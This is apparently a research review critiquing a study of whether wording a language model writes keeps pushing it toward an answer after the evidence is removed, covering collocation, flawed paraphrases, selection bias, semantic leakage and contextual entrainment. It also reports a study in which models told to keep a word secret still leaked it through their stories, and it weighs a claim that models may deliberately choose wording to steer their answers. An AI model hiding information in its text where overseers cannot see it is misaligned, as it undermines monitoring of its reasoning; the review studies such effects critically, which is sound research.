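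A rise in the raw score of "relativity" may not make the word more probable, because adding 1 to every token's score leaves all the probabilities the same. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) adds that raw scores are often on different scales in different models, but it uses them alongside probabilities because they can reveal parts of a network that lower an answer's score. This effect is hard to see in probabilities, since softmax turns a low score into a probability near zero.

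Log-odds avoid the ceiling and the floating zero, and they suit networks whose parts, such as attention heads, add their contributions together. But they compare the answer with all the alternatives at once, so they can't show whether the cue favours "relativity" in particular or any word that could name a theory. If "relativity" rises from 0.7% to 4.7% and "evolution" rises from 1.4% to 9.4%, the log-odds of "relativity" go up by about 2 units, yet "evolution" remains twice as likely as "relativity".

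A researcher can separate the two by subtracting the raw score of "evolution" from the raw score of "relativity". If the phrase merely makes theories in general more likely, this difference stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most when measures disagree, although they warn that it can rise because the alternative became less likely. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison, so their results don't show how much of the gain was specific to the answer.

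Researchers can also compare the meaning of whole outputs. Chen and colleagues tell a model that Henry likes koalas, ask for Michael's favourite food, and calculate whether the reply is closer in meaning to "koalas" than a reply to the question alone. Each pair of replies scores 1 if the reply with the cue is closer, 0 if it is further away and 0.5 if there is no difference. The average score is the leak-rate, which would be 50% by chance. This method can catch an influence spread over many possible words, such as "eucalyptus" and "leaves", that measuring one answer token would miss. But it counts a tiny increase in similarity the same as a large one, and the result depends on what the comparison software treats as similar.

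Counting written answers can easily miss a small effect. If a cue raises an answer's probability from 0.7% to 6% and the researcher samples ten replies, the answer will be absent from all ten more than half the time. Greedy decoding can exaggerate a small effect when the probabilities are near a tie. If Einstein's name raises the probability of "relativity" from 1% to 45% and the phrase raises it from 45% to 55%, the model may start writing the word only when the phrase is added. A researcher counting answers would then attribute the whole change to the phrase, although the name raised the probability by 44 points and the phrase by only 10.

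## Could common phrases and leftover clues explain the result?

Huang and colleagues attribute the transfer to connotation, meaning that "the theory of" suggests relativity even though its literal meaning does not. Their numbers support this only if the two cues in each pair mean the same thing and fit the answer equally well, and neither cue identifies the answer by itself. Of the fifteen printed test cases, at least six clearly fail one of these conditions, and several others have a simpler explanation than connotation.

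### Stock phrases

The simpler explanation is collocation, the tendency of some words to occur together far more often than chance would predict. "Theory of relativity" is a stock phrase, while "principle of relativity" is a real physics term but much rarer in ordinary text. In one Newton case, the cue ends with "discovered the law of" and the answer token is "universal", as in "the law of universal gravitation". The reworded cue ends with "revealed the rule of", and people rarely write "the rule of universal gravitation". In the Big Ben case, the cue stops partway through a name, "the Houses of", and the answer token is "Parliament".

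A program that only counts words, such as an n-gram model, would show the same effect. It estimates the next word from how often each word followed the last few words in a large collection of text. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "relativity" follows 4% of the occurrences of "the theory of" and 0.5% of the occurrences of "the principle of". The log-odds are −3.2 and −5.3, so the cue effect is 2.1 units, close to LLaMA's average of 2.24.

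Such a program would also show perfect transfer. A 5-gram model uses only the previous four words, and every printed cue is at least four words long, so the name is never among them. Replacing Einstein with James can't change the model's prediction, so its retention ratio is always 100%.

Counts of words and phrases predict much of what language models do, although the models do far more than count. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the log-probability that each model gave to words in ordinary sentences from each word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. Together these measures explained up to 98% of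 the variation, with the peak early in training, when the models relied heavily on word frequency. The share then fell, but after the first few training steps it never went below half, even for the largest models.

In the same study, larger models followed single-word frequency less closely and the statistics of five-word sequences more closely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared models with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia on unfinished sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The correlation was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. Larger models therefore seem to depend less on short stock phrases, though the largest one tested still depended on them substantially. Huang and colleagues' two models, at seven billion parameters, are within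 the range of sizes that Michaelov and colleagues covered, but today's leading systems are probably well outside it.

These correlations cover thousands of words and can't prove that collocation caused the gap for "relativity". Collocation also matters little in some tasks. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested whether models prefer grammatical sentences ("Victoria finds this book") to ungrammatical ones ("Victoria finds these book"), and rebuilt a standard test with rarer and rarer vocabulary. To measure collocation, they looked up pairs of linked words, such as a verb and its object, in the Corpus of Contemporary American English. The share of pairs that never appeared together in the corpus rose from 9.3% in the original test to 86.3% in the rarest version, yet the average accuracy of seven base models fell only from 79.7% to 76.0%.

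But a rule of grammar holds across thousands of different words, so a model can apply it to words it has rarely seen together. The fact that "relativity" follows "the theory of" is specific to those words, so a model could probably learn it only from text in which they occur together. Collocation should therefore matter much more here than it does for grammar.

### Rewordings that changed the grammar or the meaning

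GPT-5.2 was told to keep the meaning and to change as many words as possible, and these two instructions are hard to follow together. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing models across languages, argues that paraphrases are rarely equivalent. "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowing the rules, while "Can you play chess?" might be about whether you have a board. The paper concludes that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model's probabilities for two paraphrases to be more alike than its probabilities for translations of either one. It was responding to *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026), which assumed that a model should score paraphrases about equally. The dispute is about the probability of whole sentences, but the same doubt applies to the probability of the next word.

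Several of the printed pairs differ by much more than the chess questions do:

| Evidence | End of the cue | End of the reworded cue | Answer token | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winston Churchill | "What are your thoughts on the" | "What do you think about" | "war" | The article is missing, so "the" is now a likely next word |
| Hillary Clinton | "The photo was published in the" | "The image presented at the" | "New" | A publication should follow the first, an event or venue the second |
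| Burj Khalifa | "who had come to" | "came here to" | "Dub" | "Here" already gives the destination, so a verb should follow |
| Stephen Hawking | "It's a model of the" | "It's a prototype of the" | "universe" | A prototype is an early version of something people build |
| Isaac Newton | "The story of the discovery of" | "The account of the discovery process of" | "gravity" | The second phrase is awkward before any noun |

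In the Big Ben case, "the Houses of" is an unfinished name, so it has no paraphrase. GPT-5.2 rewrote it as "the UK". It presumably filled in the missing word, turned "the Houses of Parliament" into "the UK Parliament", and then dropped "Parliament". If so, it used the answer to write a phrase that was supposed to be free of it.

All of these faults probably make the answer less likely after the reworded cue, which widens the gap, and they do so whatever the prompt contains. For example, "What do you think about" lacks its article whether the person drinking tea is Churchill or Tom. Bad grammar therefore passes the transfer test just as a connotation would, and only checking the pairs themselves can distinguish the two.

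White and Arase's study gives some idea of how much such faults can matter. Its sentences also came from a program, and three native English speakers checked 720 of the pairs. In the types of sentence where the models did worse with rare words, accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points. When the researchers kept only the pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended, the fall was 4.2 points, more than a third smaller.

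In some of Huang and colleagues' pairs, both phrases mean the same thing and fit the same grammar. Examples are "walking by the" and "walking past the" before "White", "thinking about the" and "pondering the" before "economy", and the two Mount Fuji phrases. A large gap in these cases would be hard to blame on the rewording. The researchers chart ten samples for each model, but they don't compare the well-matched pairs with the poorly matched ones.

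### Evidence that stayed in the cue

In the Burj Khalifa case, the evidence-removed prompt mentions only "the building", but the cue that follows still calls it "the tallest building in the world". Anyone who knows which building that is can name the city. In the Angkor Wat case, the cue describes the largest religious monument in the world, a 12th-century temple, and the answer token is the start of "Cambodia". The Taj Mahal cue has a weaker clue, "the most beautiful monument in the world", which is an odd fit for a prompt that now mentions a mountain.

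Huang and colleagues meant to discard any cue that gave direct evidence for the answer, but these cues got through. They are right that the evidence is gone from the prompt, but it is still in the text that the model reads before it predicts the answer.

This doesn't by itself explain the gap between the two cues, because the reworded versions keep the descriptions. The Burj Khalifa becomes "the highest building in the world", and Angkor Wat is still a 12th-century temple. The clue helps the answer after both phrases and largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. (It may not cancel completely for Angkor Wat, where "largest" became "grandest". The largest monument is a matter of record and the grandest is a matter of taste, so the paraphrase is a slightly poorer clue.)

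The leftover clues stop these cases from testing transfer. Removing the name was supposed to show whether the wording still matters when the prompt no longer contains evidence for the answer. If the prompt still mentions the tallest building in the world, "had come to" could work entirely by directing the model back to that description. These cases belong with the first half of the experiment, where the evidence was still in place.

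In the Hillary Clinton case, the token "New" after "The photo was published in the" probably begins "New York Times", a sensible guess for a photograph of almost anyone. Her name was hardly evidence for that answer, so removing it does little to test whether the model still favours an answer without its evidence.

### Cues that had already led to the answer

Every original cue had already led LLaMA to the answer once, a test that the paraphrases never had to pass.

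Suppose, for example, that LLaMA has five ways of saying the same thing and is equally likely to write each. The probability that "relativity" comes next is 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% or 16%, depending on the phrase. The researchers keep only the continuations in which "relativity" does come next, so the 16% phrase supplies about half of the kept samples (16 out of every 31) and the 1% phrase about 3%. If the paraphrase is drawn at random from the same five phrases, the kept cues score about 0.9 units of log-odds higher than the paraphrases on average. The same gap appears in a prompt about James if each phrase has the same advantage there. A wider spread among the five probabilities would make the gap larger.

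Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as choosing data by a criterion tied to the outcome. It doesn't always invalidate a result. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to blanket warnings and quotes a narrower definition, under which the problem arises when the measured quantity depends on the selection rule even if there is no real effect. Here, cases were selected because the answer had followed the cue, and the measured quantity was how likely the answer was to follow it.

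A model's next-token probabilities come out the same every time, so the differences among the five phrases are real. They aren't the random noise that researchers usually risk selecting when they double dip, which disappears when somebody repeats the measurement. A model that responded only to meaning would have given all five phrases the same probability. Selection therefore can't create an effect of wording, but it can explain why the effect so consistently favours the original cue. It also means that 2.24 units probably overestimates how much LLaMA's own wording usually favours the answer it goes on to give.

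If the researchers tested DeepSeek's model on the cues selected for their effect on LLaMA, selection should have inflated DeepSeek's results less than LLaMA's. DeepSeek's results were indeed more mixed, but this is weak evidence that selection inflated LLaMA's, because the two models differ in many other ways.

LLaMA would also be less likely to write the paraphrases, because an instruction to change as many words as possible leads to choices like "pondering" and "emblem". Unfamiliar text might disrupt its prediction of what comes next. White and Arase's results suggest that rare words alone cause little of this disruption. The average log-probability per word fell by 2.58 from their most common vocabulary to their rarest, but the margin by which models preferred the grammatical sentence changed by no more than 0.24 in any of the seven base models. However, their sentences with rare words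 still followed ordinary grammatical patterns, unlike "had arrived to India".

### How much can about seventeen samples show?

On the paper's checklist, the researchers answered "yes" to whether they had reported the number of examples, and cited an appendix that gives no total. The smallest total that fits the published percentages is 17. If that is the actual total, the 15 printed cases are nearly the whole experiment, and the faults described above affect a large part of it.

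Huang and colleagues report no significance tests. The following are calculations from their published figures, on the assumption of 17 samples.

A sign test counts only the direction of each change, not its size. If the wording made no difference, each sample's score would be equally likely to rise or fall, like a coin toss. After the evidence was removed, all 17 of LLaMA's samples scored higher with the original cue. The chance of 17 tosses all landing the same way is about 0.00002.

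For DeepSeek's model, 10 samples rose and 7 fell. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about 63% of the time, so the directions alone are no evidence of transfer. If the true total were 34, with 20 rises and 14 falls, the probability would still be 39%. At the same proportions, it would take about 136 samples to pass the usual 5% threshold. With the evidence in place, 15 of the 17 samples had moved in the expected direction, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

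The sizes of the changes are stronger evidence of an effect than their directions. The ten rises averaged 3.37 units, and none of the seven falls exceeded 1. Together with the published standard deviation of the rises, 2.21, these figures set limits on the result of a t-test, which compares an average with the spread around it. The p-value is about 0.003 if the falls were all close to zero and about 0.03 if they were all close to one unit. So DeepSeek's model probably shows some transfer on these samples, mostly because of large gains in a minority of them.

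Both tests assume independent samples. But the fifteen printed cases involve only twelve people and places, and the two Einstein cases have the same answer and nearly the same final words ("the theory of" and "the principle of"). The effective number of samples is therefore somewhat below 17.

LLaMA's result is harder to dismiss as chance. Every sample rose, so whichever cases a critic removes, the rest will still agree. The result would survive the loss of eleven cases, because the probability of the remaining six all rising by chance is about 0.03. But the sign test only rules out equal odds of a rise or a fall, and the way the cues were selected already favoured the original wording. A very small p-value shows that something favours the original cues, but not whether it is a connotation, a stock phrase or a badly made paraphrase.

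### Is a stock phrase still a hidden influence?

Huang and colleagues have a good reply to the argument from collocation, which is that a collocation is itself a non-literal influence. A reader learns almost the same thing about James's lecture from "theory" as from "principle". If a model becomes several times more likely to write "relativity" after one of them, it is responding to how often the words appear together. In Huang and colleagues' own example, "the theory of" gets its connotation from the phrase "the theory of relativity". On this reading, "connotation" and "collocation" mean much the same thing.

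This preserves the finding but makes it less surprising. People also respond to word sequences. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, used eye-tracking records of 470 people reading short passages. The time people spent on a word was most closely related to how common the word was and how often it followed the word before it. This doesn't mean the readers misunderstood the passages. As the earlier argument about ideal predictors showed, a model that raises the probability of "relativity" after a familiar phrase may simply be predicting text well.

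The reply also gives little support to the broader claim. Huang and colleagues write that such connotations are "pervasive in the reasoning processes of LLMs", although they concede that their own examples are not strictly chains of thought. In every printed case the answer comes immediately after the cue, where a stock phrase has its greatest effect. A chain of thought may have hundreds of words between a suggestive phrase and the final answer. The experiment doesn't test whether "the theory of" still favours "relativity" three sentences later.

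### Did the model choose the words on purpose?

The researchers suggest in the abstract that a model "may intentionally use" unrelated words to help itself reach the answer, but later they say only that they can't exclude this. Their measurements don't show why the model wrote those words. Keeping only the continuations that reached "relativity" also tends to make the words just before it look as though the model chose them to get there.

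Evidence that the model wrote the cue on purpose would have to show that it represented the answer before writing the cue. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for such planning. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word later, and the same representation must cause it to write the words that lead up to that word. For example, a model that is going to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a".

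They also describe a case that wouldn't count. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next anyway, so the representation of Austin doesn't produce "is". The Einstein prompt could easily be similar, because "The theory of" is a natural thing to write about a physicist's lecture, whether or not the model already represents "relativity".

Models of LLaMA's size don't plan reliably even in simple cases. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests of the Qwen-3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when that was the correct article. The smallest models always wrote "a". The four- and eight-billion-parameter models were in between and had only the beginnings of a planning mechanism. Even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when finishing a rhyming couplet.

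In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked at a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Earlier research had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme before writing the second line. Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B also produced a rhyme ("a crunchy habit"), but it had improvised, because its internal features for "habit" affected its output only at the last word. A reader couldn't have told which model had planned from the finished line alone.

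*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that is merely compatible with planning from information that causes the output. Huang and colleagues have neither kind of evidence about LLaMA. They could test for a cause by suppressing the model's representation of relativity, if it has one, at the end of the Einstein prompt. If LLaMA then stopped writing "the theory of", the case that it writes those words for a purpose would be much stronger.

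An older result also counts against this explanation, at least for longer reasoning. When Lanham and colleagues paraphrased more of the model's reasoning, its final answers matched the originals more often on most tasks. That should not have happened if the model had been storing its answer in the exact wording.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The test for collocation needs a model whose training text is public. A program called infini-gram can count how often any sequence of words occurs in such a collection, and Michaelov and Levy used it on six collections of up to trillions of tokens. They converted the counts to probabilities using the longest matching sequence, with shorter ones as a fallback when a sequence never occurs. For each pair, a researcher could calculate the cue effect that the counts alone predict and subtract it from the measured effect. If little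 is left, stock phrases are enough to explain the result. The counts should come from the model's own training text, since Michaelov and Levy found that different collections gave noticeably different results.

A second test, which needs no counting, is to move the cue further from the answer. The researcher adds a neutral sentence after the cue, so that the text reads "he learned the theory of something new that day. When he got home, he told his sister all about". The cue is now outside a 5-gram model's context, so its effect on that model drops to zero. If the language model still gives "relativity" a higher probability with "theory" in the text than with "principle" in its place, the influence goes beyond a short stock phrase.

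To deal with selection, the researcher could collect twenty paraphrases of each cue, preferably ones the model itself is reasonably likely to write, and rank the original among them. An original with no advantage would rank in the middle on average. Since selection favours the original, it should be compared only with paraphrases that have also led the model to the answer at least once. The researcher could also run the procedure in reverse, starting from continuations in which the model happened to write "the principle of" before an answer and changing that to "the theory of". If "the principle of" now does better because it is the original wording, selection is probably responsible.

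Human volunteers could settle the remaining two doubts. Native speakers would judge whether the cues in each pair mean the same thing and whether the answer fits grammatically after both. A second group would read each evidence-removed prompt with its cue and write the next word. Volunteers did the same for the sentences that Jacobs and Grobol used, with at least 100 people completing each one. If many people write "Dubai" after reading about the tallest building in the world, the prompt still contains evidence for the answer, and the case should be excluded.

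A small research group could do all this for several hundred cases, because GPT-5.2 wrote the prompts and paraphrases automatically and each measurement takes a seven-billion-parameter model a fraction of a second.

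## Do cues about unrelated people and things also change answers?

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the cue sits directly before the answer. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) tested cues that come a sentence earlier in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. Given the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote "school bus driver". American school buses are yellow, but liking the colour is little reason to think someone drives one. They called this effect semantic leakage, where an irrelevant concept in the prompt pulls the output toward related ideas.

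They wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control that left the concept out. One prompt was "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", which GPT-4o completed with "eucalyptus leaves". Its control was "His favorite food is". They also introduced the leak-rate described earlier, which would be 50% by chance. All 13 models scored higher, between 61% and 86% depending on the model and the software that judged similarity. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also judged replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B Instruct. Their judgments gave the Llama model a leak-rate of 67%, a little below the software's 71% to 77%.

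Some leaks come from a meaning that a word or phrase doesn't have in the prompt. Given a sentence in which a woman "got cold feet" about speaking, GPT-4o wrote that she stayed home the next day with a hurt ankle. It also set a story about a child named Coral in a seaside town, and gave a recipe for blueberry pancakes to someone who wanted to use a blue pan.

Short stock phrases can't explain these results. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four. The four words before "school bus driver" are "He works as a", which don't include "yellow", so the model would predict the same job for someone who likes green. Cues can therefore affect answers from at least a sentence away.

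It is less clear that leakage is a mistake. Gonen and colleagues define it as a stronger connection than natural text would contain, but their leak-rate compares replies with chance, not with natural text. Neighbouring sentences usually share a topic. A writer who has just mentioned koalas is more likely than usual to mention eucalyptus, and few people would write "He likes yellow. He works as a" unless the colour was going to matter. A good predictor of text would therefore produce some leakage. The researchers accept that people disagree about whether leakage is surprising, and they compare it to semantic priming, where seeing one word changes how people respond to a related one. Asking people to finish the same 109 sentences would show how much more the models leak than people do.

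### When the koalas belong to somebody else

The models' answers could also be defended as guesses about one person. Someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus, and the model just gives this guess too much weight. An example in the 2024 study hints that this doesn't fully explain the answers, because the cue is about a different person. A Llama 2 model continued "John likes dolphins. John's father is working as" with "a marine biologist". But fathers and sons often share interests, so John's taste might be a clue to his father's job.

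Chen and colleagues removed the family tie. They put each of 246 concepts into three prompts:

- "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

They ran these prompts on nine models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and eight open models with three to eight billion parameters. The leak-rate for the last prompt stayed well above 50% in all nine. It should have fallen to about 50% if the models were only building a profile of the person in question, because Henry's koalas would then have no effect on Michael's food. Four of the nine models leaked more when the names differed than when they matched, which is about as many as you would expect if matching the names made no difference.

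This shows that leakage doesn't depend on a profile of one person. However, a reader who sees Henry and Michael in consecutive sentences will also assume that the writer had a reason to put them together. The models could be forming an impression of the whole passage, in which koalas are a likely theme, without attributing anything to Michael. The leak-rate also doesn't measure the size of each change, so similar rates for the three prompts don't prove that the concept had equally strong effects.

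### Shopping at a store and walking past it

The same researchers measured the size of the effect in a test of gender stereotypes. They collected 124 concepts that people associate with women or men, including shops, jobs, sports and school subjects, and 21 neutral ones, such as a coffee shop. In one version of each prompt, the person engages with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"), and in the other, the person is only near it ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). Each version had four wordings, for a total of 1,160 prompts.

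Chen and colleagues calculated how much each sentence shifted four base models' log-odds of "she" against "he" as the next word, compared with a sentence that named no particular place. Shopping at the store, or the equivalent for other concepts, shifted the log-odds toward the stereotype by an average of 0.81. Walking past shifted them by 0.66, which nearly doubles the odds. This gives the retention ratio of 81% mentioned earlier, which ranged from 63% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 92% for Mistral 7B. Even when the person only encountered the concept, 119 of the 124 concepts shifted the models toward the stereotype.

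The effect was large enough to change written answers. When the researchers asked all nine models for the person's likely gender, saying that the person walked past something associated with women, such as a shop, raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, placing the person near the concept kept 73% of the shift in written answers.

These results are harder to defend as good prediction than LLaMA's response to "the theory of". Chen and colleagues treat both versions of the prompt as uninformative about gender, which is too strict for the shopping version, because most customers of cosmetics stores are women. But men and women both walk past these stores, so a model that estimated gender from the facts in the sentence should have shifted its answer much less for the passer-by than for the shopper.

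Some of the other "nearby" wordings are better evidence of gender. "Someone saw an online ad for a cosmetics store" is evidence because advertisers choose their audience partly by gender. "Someone mentioned a friend working as" a nurse may be weak evidence too, because people tend to have friends of their own sex. "Someone waited for a bus in front of" the store is almost no evidence of gender. The published averages combine all the wordings, so they don't show whether the bus stop wording alone would have given 81%. A writer may also be more likely to mention a cosmetics store on the street when the character is a woman, and in that case even an ideal text predictor would change its answer slightly in response to the bus stop wording.

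The averages also combine two different results. For concepts associated with women, the published figures give a retention ratio of 73%. For those associated with men, being near the concept had a slightly larger effect than engaging with it, which seems odd. The comparison sentences may explain this. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, engaging with a male-associated concept moved the log-odds toward "he" by only 0.24, while being near one moved them by 0.45. But engaging with a neutral concept moved them toward "she" by 0.48. If the shift toward "he" is measured from the neutral concepts instead, it is about 0.72 for engaging and at most 0.68 for being nearby, so engaging has the larger effect.

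### Words that gain because they have already appeared

In all these cases the model favours a word related to the cue. A word can also become more likely simply because it appears in the prompt, which Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They asked models questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" and put something different before the question each time. It could be a fact about another fruit, an unrelated fact ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa"), or a single word, such as "Promotion", drawn at random from a collection of American English.

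In all five models, words from the added text gained probability, even when they were unrelated to the question. For example, "promotion" became more likely as the colour of a mango. The words usually started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the added text could multiply this by 10 to 100, a gain of about 2.3 to 4.6 in log-odds. LLaMA's average gain of 2.24 from "the theory of" is therefore no larger than what a word can gain from appearing once.

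A hundredfold gain may still leave a word far behind. In questions about capital cities, a distracting sentence moved the wrong city from an average rank of about 1,757 among all possible next words to about 38, yet the right answer stayed in first place. (A small share of the model's attention heads produces most of this effect.)

The meaning of a statement in the prompt affects how strongly it influences the model's answer. False statements such as "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of their last word more than true ones did. Related statements could also help the model answer correctly. Llama 3.1 8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but it favoured "Spanish" when a sentence about Russians speaking Russian came first.

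Some entrainment makes sense for a model that predicts text, because a word that has appeared once in a document is much more likely than usual to appear again. But repetition is a poor guide to filling the blank after a question about mangoes, where "Promotion" would make no sense even if it appeared earlier in the prompt.

Liu and Chu extended the work to whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. They put sentences such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, then measured how likely the model was to give the same sentence as its reply. In the six models they examined most closely, including the sentence in the prompt raised the log-probability of its tokens by an average of 2.02. That multiplies the probability of each token by about 7.5, and of a six-token sentence by roughly 180,000. The sentence can still be an unlikely reply, because long sentences start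 with tiny probabilities.

The written answers changed as well. A false statement about the subject of the question ("Tokyo is part of France") did the most harm, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4%. The instruction-tuned version's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 55.3%. Instruction tuning reduced the harm on factual questions in all three model families the researchers compared, whereas Gonen and colleagues found that it generally increased semantic leakage. They suggest that instruction tuning rewards specific, informative replies, and a reply about eucalyptus leaves is more specific than one about pizza.

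Liu and Chu also used questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about social and moral attitudes. Adding an opinion on one topic to the prompt, such as wanting neighbours who share one's customs, affected the models' answers on other topics, such as the importance of family. When a model leaned towards support without the added opinion, it still did so 82% of the time after a supportive opinion on another topic and 73% of the time after an opposing one.

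### Copying or association?

The difference between the two effects is whether the favoured word was already in the text:

| Text the model reads | Word that gains | Already in the text? | Related to the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He likes yellow. He works as a" | "school bus driver" | No | Yes |
| "Promotion What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" | "Promotion" | Yes | It is the same word |
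| "Japan is in Asia. Greece is located on the continent of" | "Asia" | Yes | It is the same word, and the topic matches |
| A prompt about James's lecture, ending "he learned the theory of" | "relativity" | No | Yes |

The Einstein example is the same kind of case as the school bus example. The word "relativity" appears in neither the prompt nor the cue, so the model can't be repeating it. Huang and colleagues cut each cue off just before the answer, so simple copying can't explain their other cases either. The model must have learned the connection between "theory" and "relativity" in training. The example still differs from semantic leakage in that "theory of relativity" is a fixed phrase, while koalas and eucalyptus are related by topic.

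Experiments don't always separate copying from leakage. A model that answers "koalas" when asked for Michael's favourite food is copying, but the leak-rate counts this as leakage because the reply is close in meaning to the concept. Liu and Chu measure the effect on sentences that were not in the prompt, but some of these share most of their words with the sentence that was. "Tokyo is part of France" differs from "Tokyo is part of Japan" by only one word, so copying could account for much of the gain.

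Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, report a clearer case of association. They gave seven large commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a secret word and told them to write a short story without mentioning it or hinting at it. The word never appeared in a story, but when the secret was "violin", one model described a stringed instrument and a bow. A model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word. For five of the seven writers, it was right between 64% and 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the other two, it scored slightly below 50%. Short jokes did not reveal the secret, mostly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the word was. These models had been told that the word mattered, though, so the result is less surprising than it would be with a passing remark about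 koalas.

Unlike the Einstein experiment, these studies don't remove evidence that was once in the prompt. The prompt about Michael never contained a reason to expect eucalyptus. The researchers measured only the row without evidence in the two-by-two grid of prompts and cues, so there is usually no full effect to compare with what remains. The shop test comes closest, because shopping at a cosmetics store is weak evidence about a person's gender and walking past it is weaker still. Even there, the model reads a new sentence about a passer-by rather than continuing from words it wrote while the shopper was still in the prompt.

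### Do larger models respond less to irrelevant words?

Larger models are slightly less prone to copying whole sentences. Liu and Chu found that an opinion in the prompt raised the log-probability of its own words by an average of 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and by 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The opinion also raised the log-probability of a supportive answer to the question that followed, by 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.27 in the larger. The same pattern held in three other model families. The researchers conclude that small models mostly repeat words while large ones respond more to topic and style, but even in the 32-billion-parameter model, the effect on the repeated sentence was twelve times the effect on the supportive answer.

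For single words, the trend depends on what the added text is. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, repeated the 2025 tests on seven models from an older family, Cerebras-GPT. The figures below are the average gains in the raw score of a word from each kind of text, with examples for the question "The capital of Germany is":

| Added text | Word that gains | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
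|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | "Munich" | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | "Paris" | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| "Dolphins are mammals." | "mammals" | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| "Telescope." | "Telescope" | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The larger models were much better at resisting false or misleading statements, but unrelated words influenced them more. Differences in the scale of raw scores between models would not explain this, because a change of scale would move all four rows in the same direction. A second model family, Pythia, showed the same pattern.

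When the random word appeared, the right answer's lead over it fell from 6.27 to 5.54 points in the smallest model and from 10.42 to 8.24 in the largest. The largest model lost more of its lead but was still less likely than the smallest to give the random word as its answer. Kukreja and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe larger models as worse at ignoring irrelevant words.

The two studies' results differ for false statements. Liu and Chu found that the pull of a false sentence rose slightly with model size. The difference may arise because their measure averages over every word in the sentence. A large model's knowledge that Tokyo is in Japan could weaken the pull of "France", but would not weaken the pull of "Tokyo is part of". Liu and Chu also used newer models, which could have contributed to the difference.

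The evidence on semantic leakage is more mixed. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four Qwen2.5 models on the original 109 prompts and 720 new ones about colours. On one of the two similarity measures, the leak-rate for the original prompts was 69% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 75% for the largest (7 billion). The 3-billion-parameter model had the highest rate, 83%, largely because it repeated the prompt. For example, when a prompt mentioned a cake with "tangerine orange icing", the model made the candles tangerine orange too.

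A model can have a low leak-rate because it hardly responds to the previous sentence, in which case it will also miss relevant information there. The smallest model often wrote the same thing whatever came before. It continued "She saw a" with a tree in the yard whether the house in the prompt was black, green, brown or orange.

Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, found the opposite trend in Llama base models, where leakage fell from 83% with one billion parameters to 69% with eight billion. They mainly studied emotional tone. For example, they checked whether the unhappy first sentence in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is" made the completion gloomier. It often did, and this effect also tended to weaken as models grew. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no consistent difference. In the instruction-trained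 Llama model with eight billion parameters, the rate fell from 65% to 60% on one set of prompts and rose from 66% to 70% on another.

The effect grows most steeply with model size in the secret-word stories. Holtzman and West detected nothing in Llama models with three and eight billion parameters, but at 70 billion the reader picked the right story 84% of the time. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the reader was right 59% of the time at four billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. A story of several hundred words gives a model far more chances to develop a theme than a favourite food does, and larger models are better at developing one. But in the study's standard set-up each model read its own stories, so the small models may have failed at reading the stories rather than writing them. The reader's skill clearly matters, since DeepSeek V3.2 matched its own stories to the right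 word 78% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 matched the same stories 87% of the time.

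## Does reasoning written under a hint still lead to the hinted answer once the hint is gone?

The cues about koalas and cosmetics stores were only a phrase or a sentence long. A reasoning model may write several pages of reasoning before it answers, and one line in the prompt may influence all of them. If someone deletes that line but keeps the reasoning, does the model still reach the same answer?

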